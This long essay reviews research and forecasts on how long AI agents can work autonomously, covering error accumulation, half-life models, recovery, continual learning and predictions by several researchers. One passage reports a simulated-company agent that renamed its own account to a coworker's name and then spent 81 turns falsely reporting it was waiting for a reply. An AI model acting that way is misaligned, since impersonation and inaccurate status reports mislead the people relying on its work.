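In his view, most long-range planning consists of short-range thinking about a long-range question. A manager deciding whether to enter a new market may look ten years ahead, but her reasoning takes an afternoon. He made an exception for activities such as forming new concepts or understanding a subject deeply, which may take a long time to learn.

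In the discussion that followed, Barak predicted that any AI working autonomously for long periods would be built from parts that make visible progress in the short term. Developers of a self-driving car, for example, would have it drive from New York to Los Angeles as a series of small trips, rather than train it on repeated cross-country drives with a reward only for arriving. Kokotajlo's recipe differs mainly in adding a little training on complete long tasks.

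### A month spent understanding something new

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued for the exception in his comments on Ngo's post. He had once spent a month or two on the early design of an unusual kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and had built up a set of concepts specific to the device. Afterwards, if someone suggested a weaker laser, he could immediately list the consequences and several ways to deal with them, even if nobody had raised the idea before.

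A person may need weeks of work before they can answer a question in seconds, and practice at answering questions quickly does not obviously teach a system to do that work. Byrnes contrasted original lidar research with summarising a 10,000-page book. Both might take a person a month, but he expected AI to manage the summary soon and thought language models would never manage the research without new algorithms. He said much the same of unusual programming tasks that would take a well-read person weeks to work out.

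Ngo agreed that AI would be able to do some one-month tasks before others, though he expected a smaller gap between them than one would otherwise think. He also doubted that the book was such an easy case. He thought AI might soon write a passable summary, but would take considerably longer to match an expert who spent a month exploring how the book's ideas relate to one another.

Byrnes's objection weakens the ladder of task lengths more than Ngo acknowledged. If two tasks that take a human the same time can differ so much, success at one length is a poor guide to when AI will succeed at the next. The objection also gives a reason to expect a lag that is unrelated to the cost of a training run. A model could be excellent at every separate step of the lidar project and still fail to build the understanding that makes the later steps easy.

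### Evolution and childhood

Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, argues from biology in *When Will AIs Develop Long-Term Planning?* (2023). Few animals do anything that requires planning more than a few days ahead. Beavers build dams and squirrels store food for the winter, but these look like specialised instincts that the animals can't apply to new problems. General long-term planning has clearly been useful to humans, so if it were easy to evolve, one might expect more animals to do it.

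Human children also take years to learn to plan far ahead, although they would presumably benefit from having the ability at birth. McCluskey wrote that children aged three to six struggle with the idea of "next week", and that children aged seven to ten are still limited in planning months ahead. He got these ages from ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence, though few parents would dispute the general pattern. He took this to suggest that AI might need longer training, or more varied contact with the world, than would be practical within ten years.

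The evolutionary half of the argument doesn't clearly separate how difficult long-term planning is from how useful it is. A mouse that will probably die within a year gains little from a two-year plan. Planning is also much more useful to a species that already has language, tools and lasting social groups, so it may have evolved late because those came late.

The order in which abilities evolved is also not a reliable guide to the order in which machines acquire them. Animals could walk over rough ground and grasp objects long before humans could write. AI writes fluent essays, yet Ngo expected people to keep their lead in manual labour beyond 2025. If anything, abilities that evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years seem harder for machines, whereas general long-term planning evolved recently.

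The time evolution took is also weak evidence of how long AI training will take. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that the animals of one generation go through many billions of steps of learning during their lives and lose what they learned when they die. Only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits survives. Pope was arguing against a different claim, that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, but his point applies here as well, because developers keep a model's learned parameters and build on them.

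Childhood is a somewhat better comparison because a child keeps what it learns. But a child's brain is still growing, and a four-year-old who can't plan next month can't do algebra either. Language models learned algebra before they could run a month-long project, so they evidently don't acquire skills in the order a child does. That gap suggests that something about planning is hard for them, but not that they will need as many years as a child to learn it.

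McCluskey's most useful point is that AI training in 2023 relied almost entirely on finding correlations in existing data, whereas children learn about cause and effect by constantly interfering with the things around them and watching what happens. He therefore expected language models to be weak at causal reasoning, and so at planning. His example of how little planning AI could do was an OpenAI system that learned to craft a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft, which takes an expert about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. The developers had rewarded the system for each item it needed along the way, so it only ever had to learn one new step at the end of a familiar sequence.

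That description of training is now out of date. An agent that learns by running commands and observing the results is intervening in its environment, even if that environment is only a computer. It is much less clear whether this teaches the agent enough about how customers or suppliers behave, because people respond to the same action far less consistently than computers do.

### How the forecasts have fared

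Along with the ladder, Ngo published a list of things he thought AI would more likely than not be able to do by the end of 2025. One was to beat any human at any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*, a question on Manifold, where people bet play money on forecasts, resolved to "no" in January 2026. The question's creator invited people to submit counterexamples and judged subjectively whether they counted, so AI could have been better at nearly all ten-minute tasks and still have failed.

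Ngo also predicted that AI would design, code and distribute whole apps without help. In early November 2025, bettors on Manifold's *Neural Nets will be able to design, code and distribute whole apps* put the chance at 29%, but that question required an app with, for example, 100,000 users, a condition Ngo had never mentioned. He also predicted that AI would do better than most peer reviewers, and in August 2025, bettors on Manifold's *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025* put the chance at 73%. These odds were opinions given before either question was resolved, so they count for less than the January result.

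Ngo may have been somewhat too optimistic about ten-minute tasks. *2025 in AI predictions* reviews a collection of forecasts for that year and finds that most also overestimated AI, although people who make striking forecasts tend to be optimists.

Ngo predicted that at the end of 2025 the best humans would still be better than AI at robustly pursuing a plan over several days, and that prediction holds up well. Kokotajlo replied that AI would be able to do nearly everything left on Ngo's list of human strengths by the end of 2027, though manual labour might take another year or two.

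On software alone, both forecasters look far too cautious. For 2026, Kokotajlo forecast 2,000 seconds and Ngo forecast 100. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon on METR's tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March she considered this clearly too low. One commenter on Ngo's post had earlier noted that horizons were growing, plausibly at an accelerating rate, and thought Kokotajlo's forecast was holding up well.

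A 50% horizon of 24 hours on METR's tasks would not by itself make a model a 24-hour AGI, because those tasks are mostly about software, while Ngo's definition also covers work such as legal advice, negotiation and therapy. Software is easy to check and offers plenty of training data, so one would expect it to be among the first fields where AI can do long tasks. Progress in software could therefore be much faster than progress across the full range of work Ngo has in mind.

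AI models completing longer software tasks than before doesn't prove that skill at short tasks carries over to long ones, because developers may have trained the models on longer tasks. A proper test would be to train a model only on tasks shorter than, say, half an hour, and then measure how well it does on tasks in the same field that take several days.

Kokotajlo's other reason was that AI would speed up research, but this speedup has started more slowly than he and his colleagues expected. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* assesses a scenario he co-wrote and finds that the boost AI gave to AI software research in 2025 was behind schedule, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the boost at the start of the year. If longer horizons came mostly from faster research, we would expect the research boost to have kept up with the scenario too. The result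 is therefore slight evidence that transfer, or direct training on long tasks, explains the growth in horizons.

Outside software, progress has been uneven. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (August 2026), Cotra, with help from two AI models, scored ten forecasts she had made in January. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her expectations, and AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions within a couple of months. This counts against the more pessimistic readings of Byrnes's argument, though solving an open problem may not require weeks of building new concepts.

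AI had progressed at video games a little faster than Cotra expected. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after about 112,000 steps spread over several months, and in June a newer Claude model finished a remake of the game in about 50 hours. Pokémon Red requires long persistence, but it is old and well documented online, so finishing it does not meet the test Cotra described in 2022. She had set a harder test with a newer game, Slay the Spire 2, in which an AI would have to match a top player with 50 hours of practice. Nobody had shown an AI doing that.

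AI had advanced least at planning events. Cotra felt that it had every skill needed to plan a child's birthday party with about 20 guests, since it can write the invitations, keep track of the replies and work out how much food to order. But she knew of no case of an AI doing the whole job. She thought one might manage it with more preparation and computation than anyone wants to put into a birthday party. An AI that could organise a wedding for 100 guests was still "very clearly far from" reality, and she expected weak judgement and unreliability to be serious obstacles in a project of that size.

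Most jobs in planning a wedding take minutes, such as writing to a caterer or moving a guest to another table. If skill at short tasks carried over as easily as Kokotajlo expected, a system that was good at those jobs should need only a little extra training to run the whole event. Cotra relied on the absence of reports of such a system, not on an experiment, but she noted that there is an obvious market for the service. The difficulty may also come less from the length of the task than from the people involved, because a caterer can change the price or stop answering, and no program can check whether the couple will like the venue.

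## How errors accumulate over a long task, and what recovery changes

A wedding takes hundreds of small jobs, and some mistakes spoil the whole event. In the simplest model of this problem, the agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ, and success falls to a given rate s after

n = ln s / ln p steps.

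An agent that is 99% reliable per step has even odds (s = 0.5) of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% reliability, the length rises to about 693 steps.

An agent is therefore more likely to fail at long tasks than at short ones. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes ten steps 90% of the time and a hundred steps 37% of the time, but a thousand steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. Raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score on a test of single steps, but lets it complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

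Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a one-step task, and the length of task it can complete with the same odds then doubles to 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. Its accuracy per step only has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, so each doubling produces a smaller gain on a test of single steps.

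### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant, using a task designed to require no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

Nearly all the models, which had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best one had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. The models made almost no mistakes when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers. The difficulty came from keeping a running total while doing both. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although their extra knowledge was of no use in the task.

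Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a flawless record, accuracy was lower than at the start, so the length of the text itself reduced it. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. A likely cause is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the same way it has gone so far, and the most likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error. Length barely reduced the accuracy of models with more than 200 billion parameters, but they still made more mistakes after seeing wrong answers.

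Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also helped within a single reply. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432, while large models answering without reasoning failed beyond about six. Telling models to check their earlier work gave mixed results, because the checks used up the context window and contained mistakes. Deleting old turns from the record worked better, but that is safe only if the task no longer depends on them.

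A real agent would do these sums with a calculator, and the main measure counts any slip as a failure even if the model later corrects it. The experiment therefore shows that accuracy per step can decline, but not how much it declines in ordinary work. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

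### Ord's half-life model

It is often unclear what counts as one step of a real project. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided the problem by measuring progress through a task in human time. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

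chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the task length and h is the agent's half-life, which is also its 50% time horizon. Success is 50% after one half-life, 25% after two and 12.5% after three. To find the 80% horizon, set the chance of success to 0.8:

t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

So the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. As a check, an agent with an 80% chance of getting through each of three stretches of work has a 51% chance of getting through all three.

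Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon much more. The last column below uses Ord's seven-month doubling time and his rounding.

| Required success rate | Task length, as a share of the 50% horizon | Wait until this horizon reaches today's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 1 year |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 2 years |
| 99% | about 1/69 | 4 years |
| 99.9% | about 1/693 | 6 years |

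Ord's curve, judged by eye, fits the results of Kwa and colleagues about as well as their logistic curve and has one fewer parameter. It predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the measured horizon was 15 minutes. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are not good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

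People did much better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. At a constant failure rate, their success at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives, would have been about 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, evidently a slip, and the corrected figure strengthens his point.) Ord thought people might be better at correcting failed parts of a task, but he also noted that averaging over people of different ability would produce a similar curve.

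### The test on Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fits the half-life model badly. The LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* quotes METR's results on its original task suite, which put Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 27 minutes. The half-life model predicts about 93 minutes, which is 0.32 times the 50% horizon of 289 minutes. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and under the half-life model even the bottom of that range implies an 80% horizon of 35 minutes.

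Part of the gap may come from the way METR fits its curve. With a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR showed that a few odd failures on very easy tasks had flattened the whole curve. When it counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change could only improve its results. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

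Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. According to a comment on the LessWrong post, Opus 4.5 succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks that take two to four hours and about half of those that take four to 16 hours. The shorter tasks were mostly about cybersecurity. If every task had the same failure rate per minute, Opus 4.5 should have done worse on the longer ones.

Mixing easy and hard tasks lowers the 80% horizon relative to the 50% horizon, even if each task has a constant failure rate. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 32 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is about 3.7 hours, from which the half-life model would predict an 80% horizon of 71 minutes. The actual 80% horizon is 42 minutes, because the hard tasks lower average success below 80% early and the easy ones then keep it near 50% for hours.

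The gap might also mean that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which medical researchers use for survival times:

chance of success = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the timescale. If k is 1, this is Ord's half-life model, and if k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, with most of the best ones between 0.6 and 0.9. For people, k was about 0.37, which he took as a sign that they are better at correcting errors. The Weibull curve fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve, with each doing better on seven of 14 models.

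These results changed Ord's mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) he wrote that AI agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 would be about 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes than a constant rate would put it, but still too long. Ord had expected this model's k to be closer to the human value, so he was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate put it with the other AI systems, though he suspected noise.

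*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that neither Hamilton's fit nor METR's can show how the failure rate changes during a task. If METR's curve is no steeper than β = 1, some mixture of tasks with constant failure rates reproduces it exactly, but so can a mixture of tasks whose failure rates rise with time.

Zhao therefore compared repeated attempts at the same task. If a task's failure rate is constant, succeeding at it twice is as likely as succeeding once at a version twice as long. If the failure rate falls as the work goes on, the longer version must be more than twice as long to be equally hard, and if the rate rises, less than twice as long. On METR's data, no model's 95% interval lay entirely in the range that implies a falling rate. For the five most capable models in the original release, including Opus 4.5, the intervals from attempts run at different times lay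 entirely in the range that implies a rising rate.

That result is fragile. On METR's newer suite, it disappears for tasks whose length was measured by timing people rather than estimated. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint that relied heavily on AI for the mathematics, and it rests on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Even if those assumptions hold, a rising rate could just mean that a task's difficulty for AI grows faster than the time a person needs.

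Still, repeated attempts show that tasks differ a great deal. Zhao cites work by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, who found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. These differences, together with the flattening effect of easy failures, explain the gap for Opus 4.5 at least as well as the idea that agents become more reliable as they work.

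### An agent that repairs its mistakes

The formula pⁿ applies only if every mistake is final. Programmers often make mistakes and still finish their projects, because they find and fix most of their mistakes.

Suppose an agent makes an error at one step in a hundred, and each error stays in the work for an average of 20 steps before the agent finds and repairs it. The work then contains an average of 0.2 unrepaired errors at any moment. If errors arrive at random, the chance that it contains none is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. That chance is practically the same after 100 steps as after 100,000. Without repairs, the same agent would have a 37% chance of flawless work after 100 steps and essentially none after 1,000.

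An agent that notices and repairs errors as fast as it makes them has no fixed limit on task length. If repairs fall behind, unrepaired errors build up with every step and the limit returns. Faster repair also improves the quality of the work. If each error remained for 200 steps, the chance of finding the work free of errors would be only about 14%.

This is the main reason some forecasters expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. A comment on the LessWrong post describes Kokotajlo's reasoning. An AI system can improve by performing better whatever the time available, or by making better use of additional time. The first kind of improvement could keep horizons growing exponentially for as long as it lasts. With the second, AI may eventually use additional time as well as people do. People would then never overtake it, however long the task, so its horizon relative to theirs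 would be infinite.

### Doubling times that keep shrinking

As in Kokotajlo's 2023 forecast, growth that keeps speeding up can reach infinity in a finite time. If the first doubling of the horizon takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

The first n doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

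| Doublings | Growth in the horizon | Time at a constant 4 months each | Time if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 20 months | 16 months |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 40 months | 26 months |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 80 months | 35 months |
| 30 | about 1 billion times | 120 months | 38 months |

The 40-month deadline depends entirely on the assumption that each doubling will always take 10% less time than the last. If the reduction were 5%, the deadline would be 80 months, and at 1% it would be 400 months. If doubling times stopped shrinking at one month, there would be no deadline. There might be none even if they kept shrinking toward zero. For example, if the doublings took 4, 2, 1⅓ and 1 months, and so on (four months divided by the number of the doubling), their total time would still grow without bound.

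We can't tell from the data which pattern is right. After five doublings, the constant and shrinking versions in the table differ by less than four months, and a confidence interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.5 covers more than three doublings. An observed speed-up could also come from more training or better research, without any change in how well agents recover from errors.

Hamilton found no clear link between k and model size. Larger models failed less overall, but their failure rates did not fall more steeply as a task went on. At face value, this is slight evidence that past growth did not come from better recovery. But Zhao's objection applies here too, because k describes a whole set of tasks and may have little to do with recovery.

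### Mistakes that an agent cannot undo or does not notice

Even a small share of irreversible mistakes brings back a limit on task length. If the agent above repairs 99 of every 100 errors and the remaining one is fatal, it makes a fatal error about once every 10,000 steps and has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 6,900 steps. That is still about 100 times as long as the task it could finish with the same odds without repairs.

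Some kinds of work involve more irreversible mistakes than others. A commenter in the forum discussion *METR Time Horizons* suggests that plenty of backups can make a computer environment fairly reversible, but thinks this is much harder to achieve in military operations. Restoring a backup also doesn't undo actions outside the system it came from. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an agent restored from a saved state may repeat a payment it has already made.

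Noticing errors is probably the harder problem. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It could have kept waiting indefinitely, because nothing prompted it to check whether the message had reached the right person.

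In a study of 95 failed runs of systems made up of several agents, the original error typically came about a fifth of the way through, long before its effects became visible. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of all runs, but no response removed the error. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough to recover in only 35 of the 95 runs. In many of the others, the fault lay in a plan that the agent would have followed again.

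The study covers only failures, so it cannot show how often agents notice an error, fix it and succeed. Another limitation is that an AI model did the annotation. Still, the study suggests that many agents fail to recover even though they have the information they need. If so, a separate checker that reads the evidence the agent didn't use might help a good deal, even if the underlying model stays the same.

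### The cost of retries and checks

If an agent cannot repair its work, someone can discard the work and start again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this takes 1/p attempts on average, provided that someone can recognise a success. On the half-life model, an agent has a one in 16 chance of completing a task four half-lives long, so it needs 16 attempts on average, each as long as the whole task.

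Cheaper computation makes it affordable to attempt a task many times, but it does not reduce the human work of checking each attempt. If checking one attempt takes a person 10% as long as doing the task by hand, checking 16 takes 1.6 times as long as doing it by hand. On tasks that are easy to check, a program judges the attempts, so almost none of this human work remains.

Checking in stages takes much less work. If the agent does the same task in four parts, each one half-life long, and repeats a part only when it fails, each part takes two attempts on average. That makes an average of eight short attempts, equal to two full lengths of the task instead of 16. Human checking time falls from 1.6 times the length of the task to 0.2 times. But this depends on finding errors at the end of the part in which they occur. A design choice that looks fine in the first week and causes trouble in the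 third passes the early checks, and the agent then has to redo everything built on it.

Repeated attempts also help less than these averages suggest, because they are not independent. A model's attempts at a task usually all succeed or all fail, so a model that fails a task once would often fail it 16 times.

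## Memory and learning during the task

A person who fails at the same task sixteen times has usually learned something by the last attempt, but a language model starts every attempt with the same weights and learns nothing from earlier ones unless someone puts a record of them into its context. Byrnes thinks the need to learn matters more than a task's length. In his view, a month-long task is hard for AI if a person would spend that month getting to know something unfamiliar, and the number of hours only roughly indicates how much they would have to learn.

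Besides his lidar project, Byrnes gives another example in the comments on *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. Someone who is good at tinkering receives a strange machine, unlike anything on the internet. They take it apart, put it back together, loosen one part and watch what happens to the others. After some weeks they can, within a second, answer a question about the machine or suggest an improvement, as he could with the lidar.

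Byrnes would rather measure a task by how long someone who had read the whole internet would have to train to do it. Ngo objected that a college graduate needs no training to finish a long video game, summarise a book or spend a month planning an event, yet AI in 2023 could do none of these. This is a good objection, because AI still could not plan an event in Cotra's review three years later. Something other than missing knowledge must make such tasks hard.

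### Weights and context

Byrnes's explanation is that a model can do things with knowledge in its weights that it cannot do with knowledge in its context. He says that no text given to GPT-2 would turn it into GPT-3, its much more capable successor. He defended the idea in 2026 with a thought experiment about linear algebra, in the discussion under his post *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*.

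Suppose developers remove linear algebra and everything that builds on it from a model's training data, then put several linear algebra textbooks into its context and ask questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail. It produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the earlier layers have worked out. But understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. If the chain of new concepts is too long for the layers, the model can't complete it in one pass. It can write notes, but on the next pass it has to make sense of them with the same weights. A student would find the first page just as baffling, but her brain changes as she studies, and after a few weeks the same page makes sense.

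A commenter, Alex, agreed that current models would fail but didn't think they had to. A model that reasons in writing gets a new pass for every token. If it works out what a matrix does and writes a clear explanation, the early layers may be able to absorb that explanation on the next pass, leaving the later layers free for the next concept. Reinforcement learning could train the model to write explanations that suit it. Byrnes replied that the textbooks already contain clear explanations, and that the model's own reasoning is just a few more pages of textbook.

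Byrnes says that nobody has run the experiment. As indirect support, he cites the billions of dollars that AI companies spend on training data each year and the trouble that models have with unusual private code. Both facts are weak evidence, because we would also expect them if learning from context worked but was less effective than training. Byrnes calls his point narrow and asks readers not to conclude that language models can't reach superintelligence.

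### Taking over from the notes

Byrnes has also proposed a test of whether a long task needs accumulated understanding. Alice has been working on a task for a while when her employer replaces her with Bob, a capable generalist, who talks to her briefly and looks through her notes. If Bob can then continue smoothly, the task is long but needs little accumulated understanding, and Byrnes expects AI to become able to do tasks like it. An AI agent is in Bob's position whenever its context fills up and the harness restarts it with a summary.

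Summarising a very long book mostly passes the test. Bob can read Alice's summaries of the first 40 chapters and start on the 41st, although he may miss a connection that she would have noticed.

Only some of the work of running a company can be handed over quickly. A new manager can take over the payroll or a contract renewal within a day, but needs months to learn which customers are about to leave and why the engineers refuse to touch a certain part of the product. Companies survive a change of chief executive partly because the other employees stay and still know these things. If AI agents ran the whole company and restarted every morning with no memory of earlier days, no one there would have that knowledge.

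Developing a new theory fails the test. Halfway through, Alice's notes consist of half-formed concepts that make sense only to someone who has worked with them, and Bob would need weeks to catch up with her. Byrnes says even Alice's past self would get little from the notes if they were sent back in time to her.

These cases differ in how fast the time a handover takes grows. Suppose an agent's context has room for 40 hours' worth of work. If catching up always takes an hour, the agent can continue indefinitely. But if catching up takes 5% of all the hours worked so far, the agent will spend half of each session on it when the project reaches 400 hours, and at 800 hours it will have no time left for new work. Either doubling the context or halving the time it takes to absorb the notes would raise the limit to 1,600 hours. If Byrnes is right about theories and strange machines, however, neither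 improvement would help, because no amount of reading gives the agent the understanding it needs.

The test is less clear in practice. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, asked how many real projects can be handed over that easily. He added that a project may look easy to hand over only in hindsight, because Alice has to decide what to write down before she knows what Bob will need.

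### Ruthenis and Kokotajlo on staying on target

Ruthenis makes a version of this argument in *A Bear Case* (2025), where he defines genuine agency as staying on target even after a task has become very complex when described using the patterns the model had memorised at the start. An online shop, for instance, begins as a familiar pattern with a catalogue and a basket. Six months later it may contain a discount rule that exists because of one supplier and a workaround that three other parts depend on, and no memorised pattern covers the combination.

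Ruthenis thought that newer models had simply memorised more patterns, so they could work for longer before losing track of a task but were no better at working out how to proceed. He pointed to coding agents that broke down once a codebase became complex and to game-playing agents that got stuck in loops. He discounted METR's results because its tasks used unusually clean environments.

Kokotajlo and Ruthenis discussed this, and both considered general long-horizon agency the most important ability. Kokotajlo thought that models had probably been improving at it for several years and would continue to, especially as developers trained them in many different environments. Ruthenis expected some transfer from such training, but only to agency with a fixed horizon. He had once expected reasoning models to learn a compact method for reasoning productively for any length of time. Instead, OpenAI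 had to train a new model each time, from o1 to o3, to extend how long the reasoning stayed useful. He expected agents to follow the same pattern, with each extension requiring steeply more computation.

METR's horizons have since grown to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which counts against predictions of little progress. This growth doesn't decide between the two explanations, because a larger stock of patterns would also lengthen horizons. The amount of extra training needed for each extension would be better evidence. If Ruthenis is right, that amount should keep rising steeply, but it should keep falling if a model has learned the general skill.

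Mathematics is a harder problem for his forecast. Ruthenis expected that longer reasoning would not solve mathematics, and said that if it did, his other predictions might no longer hold. AI agents have not solved mathematics as a whole, but by August 2026 they had settled more open questions than his account would lead one to expect. His last stated view is from September 2025, in a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025). He was surer than ever that language models would not scale to AGI, but still gave about a 20% chance that they would turn out to be transformative or catastrophic.

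### An employee who never gets better at the job

Patel came to a similar view by using the models. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he describes spending over a hundred hours on tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. These are short tasks that involve only language, and he rated the models five out of ten at them. A human editor might start at the same level but would improve by noticing what the audience likes. Within a session, the models' suggestions became good after Patel had rewritten several bad paragraphs, but by the next session the models had lost everything they had learned about his taste.

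Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. Nobody learns to play from the instructions, however good they become. Summaries have the same weakness. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would sometimes undo an optimisation it had worked out with Patel because the session summary had left out the reason for it.

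Patel's examples suggest that a lack of continual learning also limits AI at short tasks when doing them well depends on knowing a particular person or workplace. He guessed that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he attributes AI's limited use at firms to missing abilities rather than to slow adoption of new technology. He gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn on the job as humans do by 2032.

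Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that AI learning differs from human learning in degree. People mostly learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and reinforcement learning could do much the same. AI is worse at judging its own work and needs more examples for each lesson, but it is improving on both counts. He thought some fine-tuning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and that companies had not made fine-tuning easy because other weaknesses were limiting AI more. On software tasks of about three hours, for example, agents in mid-2025 typically failed because they were confused or bad at acting as agents.

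Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI will be able to learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028. Most of the gap between his forecast and Patel's comes from his expectation that AI will be speeding up AI research by then. He also described a route in which developers fine-tune a model on its recent work every week and later every day. Continual learning would then arrive gradually, as the delay between experience and training shrinks, rather than through one breakthrough.

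### Old skills and missing parts

Ege Erdil, an AI forecaster, expects AI to become slower and more expensive as it takes on longer tasks that involve more action and more kinds of input. He bases this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things that are hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse. Human brains faced little evolutionary pressure to be good at arithmetic, and computers do it billions of times faster. Erdil estimates that the advantage falls to about a thousandfold for translation and less than tenfold for agentic work such as compiling a research report.

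He concludes that AI will at first need at least as much computation as the people it replaces. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, all the Nvidia data-centre chips in the world at the end of 2024 had the computing power of about four million human brains. He projects that 20 years of falling prices and $10 trillion a year of spending would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. His median forecast for the automation of all remote work is also 20 years, with about a 30% chance that it happens within ten.

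Erdil's figures are about speed and cost, and an agent five times as fast as a person is still useful. Managing a project also may not be one of the ancient skills, since general long-term planning evolved recently. But learning from experience in unfamiliar surroundings is ancient, and a rat can do it in a new maze. Moravec's paradox therefore supports Patel's worry about learning more than it supports a worry about task length itself.

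Seth Herd, who studied human cognition before turning to AI, thinks the gap is smaller than it looks. He compares a language model to a person with excellent language skills, wide general knowledge and a good working memory, but almost no episodic memory, which is memory for particular past events. The model also lacks self-direction, the ability to manage its own thinking and decide what to learn. Herd considers both fairly easy to improve and expects models to become good at long tasks once they have them.

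If he is right, the cost of training on long tasks matters less. People usually master a long project by asking someone how it is done, or by studying it, checking their work as they go and remembering what they found. They rarely do so by repeating it hundreds of times. An agent that could learn the same way would need far less practice on long tasks.

One participant in the discussion replied that improving memory is much easier than making it good enough for real work. About two years passed between the first paper on prompting models to reason step by step and a model built around the idea. Self-driving cars seemed close in 2007 but were still only partly in service nearly two decades later. Herd agreed that, without breakthroughs in memory and learning, an AI that can learn anything might take up to three years to start doing substantial work and would then progress only slowly toward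 doing most remote jobs. His case is also hard to assess because he declined to say publicly how he would improve episodic memory.

### The HORIZON experiment

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied where and why agents fail as tasks get longer. Their benchmark, HORIZON, has more than 700 tasks in which agents use websites, run commands on an operating system, query databases or control a simulated robot. The researchers measure a task's length by the fewest actions it requires, so an agent's wasted actions don't make the task count as longer. For example, finding and buying a pair of headphones for under $200 takes at least eight actions.

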